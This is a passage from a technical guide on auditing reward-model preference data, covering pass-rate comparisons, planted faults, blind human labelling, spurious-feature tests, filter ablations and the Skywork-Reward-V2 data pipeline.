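All three were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset that Crome builds on. This is consistent with the other results, because held-out pairs come from the same labelling process as the training pairs and so contain the same systematic errors. A reward model that stops relying on length will lose accuracy on pairs where length happened to predict the label, even if its judgements have improved. Crome's advantage therefore also depends on the test data, and a builder whose prompts resemble UltraFeedback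 more than RewardBench may see less of it.

The gains also don't show that Crome's edits contain few errors. If the errors are mostly random, a reward model can learn the right direction from data with many wrong labels, as the calculations at the start of this section show. Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the experiment using a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, to name the qualities and write the edits. The RewardBench average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still well above RRM's. If the weaker model made more mistakes, the method still worked fairly well despite them.

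The results support the pipeline as a whole. Crome differs from RRM in its edits, tie-labelled pairs and verification, so comparing the two can't show how much each part contributed. The experiments that separate the parts vary the kind of tie-labelled pair or the model that writes the edits. None of these results isolates the effect of fluency scoring. It may have removed garbled text that would have done harm, made no difference, or removed useful pairs whose loss the rest of the pipeline made up for.

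To measure what the fluency check contributes, a builder would have to train one reward model on the pairs that pass every check and another on those pairs plus the ones only the fluency check rejected. Srivastava and colleagues report that models of this size take 10 to 16 hours to train on eight GPUs. Because scores vary so little between runs, three runs of each version should be enough to detect a half-point difference on RewardBench.

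## Auditing a dataset that has passed its checks

An audit estimates how many faults remain after filtering and tests whether the filters have biased the data. A builder can do it in five steps, starting with records that take almost no effort to keep and ending with training runs.

### Compare pass rates, including the rejected pairs

Rejected pairs are the best evidence of what the filters do, so it is better to store them than to delete them. A builder who stores each one with the name of the check that rejected it, its score, edit type, target quality, language, length and text format can then compare pass rates between groups in a few hours.

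A low pass rate can mean that a group has more bad pairs or that the check rejects more of its good ones. Someone has to read a sample of the rejected pairs to tell which. The customer-service conversations that Chang and colleagues generated illustrate this, because people had labelled 150 pairs before two judges filtered them. In the table, a label counts as correct if it matches the human majority.

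| Criterion | Pairs kept | Correct labels rejected | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 42 of 50 | 6 of 45 | 2 of 5 |
| Solving the problem | 36 of 50 | 6 of 34 | 8 of 16 |
| Clarity | 26 of 50 | 10 of 31 | 14 of 19 |

The judges kept far fewer of the clarity pairs than of the friendliness pairs, mainly because more of the clarity pairs had wrong labels. But they also rejected about a third of the correctly labelled clarity pairs, compared with 13% for friendliness. With samples this small, that difference in rejection rates could be due to chance, so a builder would read more rejected clarity pairs before changing the filter.

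Replacing rejected pairs can hide differences in pass rates. Over all attempts, the judges passed 70% of the friendliness pairs and 52% of the clarity pairs. Chang and colleagues replaced rejected pairs, so the final dataset looks nearly balanced, with 355 friendliness pairs and 316 clarity pairs. Pass rates should therefore count every attempt.

The comparison should also include the model that wrote each response. In an appendix, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models tend to score text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. If a builder filters data with one of these reward models, text from its family may pass more often than it should.

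Five qualities, two directions of editing and four length bands make 40 groups, and about two of them will fall outside a 95% range by chance even if the filter treats all groups alike. A difference is worth pursuing if it is large or appears again in a new batch.

### Plant pairs with known faults

Rejected pairs can't show how many faults the checks missed. To measure that, a builder can take pairs that people have confirmed as sound, add one fault to each, and send them through the whole pipeline among the ordinary pairs. Using the egg example, the main kinds of fault are:

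- **False fact.** An upgrade meant to improve clarity also changes ten minutes to three.
- **Swapped label.** The response that gives three minutes becomes the chosen one.
- **Off-target edit.** An edit meant to lower accuracy keeps the right time and drops the cooling step.
- **Changed meaning in a tie.** A paraphrase turns "ten to twelve minutes" into "ten to twenty".

If a judge catches 140 of 200 swapped labels, its catch rate is 70%. The 95% margin of error is

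1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 percentage points. With only 35 planted pairs, the margin would be about 15 points.

The catch rate for one kind of planted fault applies only to that kind. A judge might catch 95% of swapped labels and 30% of changed meanings, and its average would depend on how many of each the builder had planted. The builder should also run 200 sound pairs through the judge to measure how often it rejects good data. The formula given earlier uses the catch rate and this false rejection rate to estimate how many wrong labels remain.

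A judge can score faulty responses higher than sound ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares the scores that five judges gave to 35 responses that broke off early and 365 that didn't, all from an AI dental hygiene coach. Every judge gave the broken-off responses lower scores for following instructions, but the average drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. An answer that stops early is incomplete by definition, yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored the broken-off responses slightly higher on completeness than those that finished (0.81 against 0.78), so a filter based on that score would have kept them.

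The coach had produced those broken-off responses by itself, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being unusually detailed up to the point where they stopped. Planting avoids this because the builder can cut off a sound response and compare the judge's scores for the two versions.

Generating 800 faulty pairs costs very little, but people have to confirm that each one contains the intended fault and no other. At one minute per pair, this takes about 13 hours. Each planted pair also needs a hidden identifier so that the builder can remove it before training.

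Planted faults tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the catch rate for real faults is probably lower. The test is more realistic when the planted faults are copied from errors that people have found in the dataset.

### Have people label a blind sample

To estimate the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, people have to check a random sample of the pairs that passed. The reviewers should see the prompt and the two responses in random order, without the label, the edit instruction or the judge's verdict. After they choose the better response in each pair, a program compares their choices with the labels.

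If 20 of 400 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 points. If a sample of 300 has no errors, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% a sample of that size would have no errors only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. These figures describe the dataset as a whole. If only 20 of the sampled pairs are in Hindi and none has an error, the error rate for Hindi could still be as high as 14%. A builder who cares about one language or type of edit needs a separate sample for it.

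When a reviewer disagrees with a label, either could be wrong, and even a majority of three reviewers can be mistaken. Someone with more knowledge and time should therefore settle each disagreement. They should also recheck some of the pairs where the reviewers agreed with the label, since both may be wrong.

People checking a judge's work are most likely to miss the same errors as the judge when a false answer is well written. They can see at once whether a response is fluent, detailed and confident, but they have to look things up to check its facts. If that is slow or impossible, they will tend to rely on the writing.

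The remedy is to make the facts easy to check. The audit can give reviewers a search engine, reference texts and a way to run code. For counterfactual edits, the screen can highlight the words that differ, and the first question can be about them ("Which cooking time is correct?"). Asking reviewers to record the source they used makes it harder for them to choose on impression alone.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much such help adds. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and a reward model trained on each result. Its average benchmark score started at 71.0:

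| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and rules for using them | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this check, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large for that.

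Tools can also make the audit less independent. To save time, Liu and colleagues had language models mark many responses as correct or incorrect before the annotators read them. This is sensible for producing labels, but in an audit, a reviewer who sees such a mark may simply accept it. Reviewers should decide before they see any model's label, and check the facts against original sources where they can.

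This step is affordable because the sample is small. Liu and colleagues estimate that each pair cost 10 to 70 US cents to annotate and took ten seconds to five minutes. At the upper end of both ranges, 400 pairs would cost 280 dollars and take 33 hours. Chang and colleagues paid six annotators 50 dollars each to label 150 pairs three times over. That comes to 2 dollars a pair, about 80 times the cost of producing one.

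### Predict the label from features that shouldn't matter

Even if the labels in the sample are right, they may be easy to predict from features other than quality. To check this, a builder can record the differences in length, perplexity and formatting between the two responses in each pair, and which response was rewritten. The builder then trains a simple classifier on these features for most of the pairs and tests whether it can predict the chosen response in the rest. All pairs that share a prompt must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, in a dataset like Crome, the classifier could train on some edits of a response and recognise the text in the others.

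With 2,000 test pairs, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, give or take about 2 points. Accuracy above that range means the features predict the label in this dataset, so a reward model could learn to use them. But the features aren't necessarily spurious. Length should predict some labels, because a complete answer is often both longer and better.

Human labels for similar pairs are a better baseline than 50%. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the pairs that people labelled and 72% of those in the finished dataset. If a reward model used only length, its bonus for the longer response would rise from ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 to ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94. The extra 12 points probably come from the editing or the filters. A builder can find out which one is responsible by repeating the count before and after each filter.

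Average accuracy can hide a rare feature that predicts the label perfectly. In a test of RRM, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses. A classifier that looked only for this phrase would be right on all of those pairs and on half of the others, so its overall accuracy would be

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

This looks harmless, but the ordinary reward model learned to prefer responses with the phrase. For each feature, a builder should therefore count only the pairs where one response has the feature and the other doesn't, and report how often the response with the feature wins.

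The order of the responses needs the same test if the reward model will compare them directly. In Chang and colleagues' final dataset, the better conversation came second in 511 of 1,000 pairs, and in 45.5% to 54.3% of pairs in each subgroup they checked. These figures are consistent with a random order.

#### Hiding part of the input

Another approach is to train a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only part of the input. For preference data, the obvious version leaves out the prompt. If the classifier can still predict which response was preferred, the label may depend on something other than how well the response answers the prompt.

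High accuracy is harder to interpret here, because a response can contain enough information to judge it. A reader doesn't need the question to see that "hard-boil the egg for three minutes" is bad advice. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues removed the question from the input of reward models that score maths solutions. Using one of these models to choose among 16 solutions to each problem raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question, and to 66.1% without it.

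Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. But worked solutions often repeat the numbers from the question, so much of the question may have remained in the input after it was removed. Changing the numbers in the question also disturbed the scores more than removing the question did, which suggests that the models compared the solution with the question. Removing the prompt is a more informative test when the prompt determines which response is better, as with "answer in three paragraphs". Accuracy without the prompt should be close to chance on such pairs if the instructions vary between prompts.

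In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the beginning of each response and tested them on RewardBench. With one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% for full responses, 76.4% for the first 40% of each response and 69.9% for the first quarter. With another, training on the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%. A reward model could therefore do well on such a benchmark after learning little about how responses end. This doesn't prove that the signal is spurious, because a good answer may well be better from its first sentence.

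Counterfactual edits allow a stricter version of the test. The builder deletes from both responses the passage that the edit was meant to change, then uses the classifier to predict the label from the remaining text. If the edit changed nothing else, the remaining texts are identical and accuracy should be about 50%. Accuracy well above that shows that the edits also changed something else in a consistent direction. The test works best for edits to a single fact, because an edit for clarity may have to change the whole response.

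#### When the classifier fails

A dataset can have flaws even if a classifier does no better than chance on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) studied SNLI, a dataset in which models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had set aside the examples that a model could solve from the second sentence alone and considered the rest hard. A model that saw the second sentence and a few trivial patterns from the first solved 15% of the hard examples.

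Preference data can contain patterns that appear only when two features are checked together. Suppose half the prompts end in a question mark, and the longer response always wins for those prompts while the shorter one always wins for the rest. Length alone then predicts 50% of the labels, as does the prompt alone, but together they predict every label. Running the length test separately on each type of prompt would reveal this.

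A small test set can also hide a weak relationship between a score and the preference labels. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that one of its scores picked the chosen response about half the time, and concludes that the score is unrelated to preference labels. The test set had only 300 pairs, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. It also combined chat, maths and safety pairs, so opposite relationships in different categories could cancel out.

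Testing simple features takes minutes on an ordinary computer. A classifier that reads the responses needs a short training run.

### Train with and without each filter

Training the reward model with each filter left out in turn is the most expensive step, but the only one that shows whether a filter improves the model. It extends the comparison suggested earlier for fluency scoring to every filter. Four filters (fluency, label, isolation and confidence) require five versions of the data, one with all four filters and one without each. Three runs on each version make 15 training runs. At 300 US dollars a run, the price Srivastava and colleagues gave for training a baseline, the total is 4,500 dollars, and larger datasets cost more.

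Leaving out a filter also makes the dataset larger, so the builder should train on samples of equal size to separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. Two filters that catch the same faults can both look useless if the builder leaves them out one at a time, because the remaining filter still removes those faults. The builder should train a version without either filter before dropping both.

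A filter can also seem useless because the test contains none of the faults the filter removes. A builder can check the test by adding a known artefact, like the planted phrase in the RRM experiment, to some chosen responses. If the test can't detect the artefact's effect on the reward model, it is too weak to show that a subtler bias is absent.

#### Edited errors and natural errors

The test set should include both controlled pairs, like those used to measure bias in the previous section, and natural errors, which a model makes when asked for a good answer. A natural error may follow from a plausible misunderstanding and affect the whole response, whereas an error added by editing often changes a few words. A reward model trained on edited errors could become good at detecting small changes without getting much better at judging ordinary answers.

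There is little direct evidence on this, but benchmark scores give some indication. The two responses in each RM-Bench pair differ only slightly, for example in a word that introduces a factual error. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use models' own answers to difficult questions with known solutions. The table shows the percentage accuracy reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Model | RM-Bench (edited) | PPE Correctness (natural) | JudgeBench (natural) |
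|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.2 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Several LLM judges combined | 89.0 | 89.6 | 87.8 |

Models that do better on edited errors generally also do better on natural ones, with exceptions. From one version of the older Skywork model to the other, accuracy on edited errors fell by 7 points while accuracy on natural errors rose slightly. The newer Skywork model was about 4 points more accurate than the combined judges on edited errors but 6 to 8 points less accurate on natural ones.

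These benchmarks differ in more than the source of their errors. The questions in PPE Correctness and JudgeBench are hard, and a judge can work through a problem before answering, while this kind of reward model gives a score directly. The figures show that a score on edited errors is a poor substitute for a test on natural ones, but because of these differences they don't show that training on edited errors fails to transfer.

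Such a test is easy to build for questions with known answers. The builder collects several responses to each question from the models that the reward model will score, then pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. For other prompts, the errors that people found in the blind sample are a good starting point for the test.

### Human checks guiding automated ones in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used several of these steps to build the dataset for Skywork-Reward-V2, not just to audit it afterwards. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of the pairs had at least some text written by language models. They kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them.

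The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Annotators labelled some of the pairs with the help of search engines and other tools, and these became the gold set. Language models labelled others, which became the silver set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and looked for unchecked pairs similar to those it had ranked wrongly or without confidence. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human label, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

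- 8 if p was 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher

A wrongly ranked pair led to eight new pairs, a pair with p = 0.6 to four, and a pair with p = 0.95 to one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using prompts that included up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. Each human label could therefore influence many automated ones.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. A pair stayed if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its label. Language models decided the rest, again with human-labelled examples in their prompts. The team also trained a second reward model on human-checked pairs only, then kept only pairs whose labels agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

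Liu and colleagues keep the pairs on which the reward model and the label agree and focus their effort on the disagreements, which is close to the opposite of Crome's confidence filter.

Several experiments show how much the human labels contributed. In the first round, filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it 2.3 points above the starting model. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts was worth 0.9 points. The gap grew over the eight rounds of the first stage:

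| Data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human labels | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Reversing the labels of rejected pairs added 4 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, and the guided process presumably identified the wrong labels more accurately.

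Liu and colleagues also had people check samples from both groups. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the second stage had kept and with 92% of those it had reversed. When two older reward models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%. The report doesn't give the size of these samples, so the margin of error is unknown. It's also unclear how many of the 14% of kept labels that people disputed were wrong, since people make mistakes too.

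The annotators worked mainly on pairs with a clear answer and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the results are less informative about matters of taste. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, a tiny fraction of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset.

### What to repair and what to report

For each audit result, the table lists the most likely cause, the repair to try first, and what the dataset's documentation should report so that others can judge it.

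| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, length or edit type rarely passes | Worse pairs, or a check that is too strict for that group | Read its rejected pairs, then fix the edits or change the check | Pass rates by group, counting every attempt |
| A judge misses most planted faults of one kind | The prompt doesn't ask about that fault, or the judge lacks the knowledge | Ask about it separately, or use ground truth | Catch rate for each fault, rejection rate for sound pairs, and the numbers tested |
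| People find more errors than the planted faults suggested | Real errors are subtler or of another kind | Plant copies of the errors they found and improve the check | Sample size, errors found, margin of error, and the sources reviewers could use |
| Length or style predicts the label better than in human-labelled pairs | Side effects of editing, or uneven filtering | Find the step responsible, then rebalance and test other features again | How often the response with each feature wins, before and after filtering |
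| The label is predictable after removing the edited passage | Edits change more than their target | Rewrite those pairs, or drop them | Accuracy on the remaining text |
| Leaving out a filter makes no difference | The filter is redundant, or the test lacks the faults it removes | Leave out overlapping filters together, and test on planted faults | Results with and without each filter, and the number of training runs |
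| The reward model detects edited errors but misses natural ones | The training errors are too artificial | Add pairs built from models' real mistakes | Separate scores for edited and natural errors |
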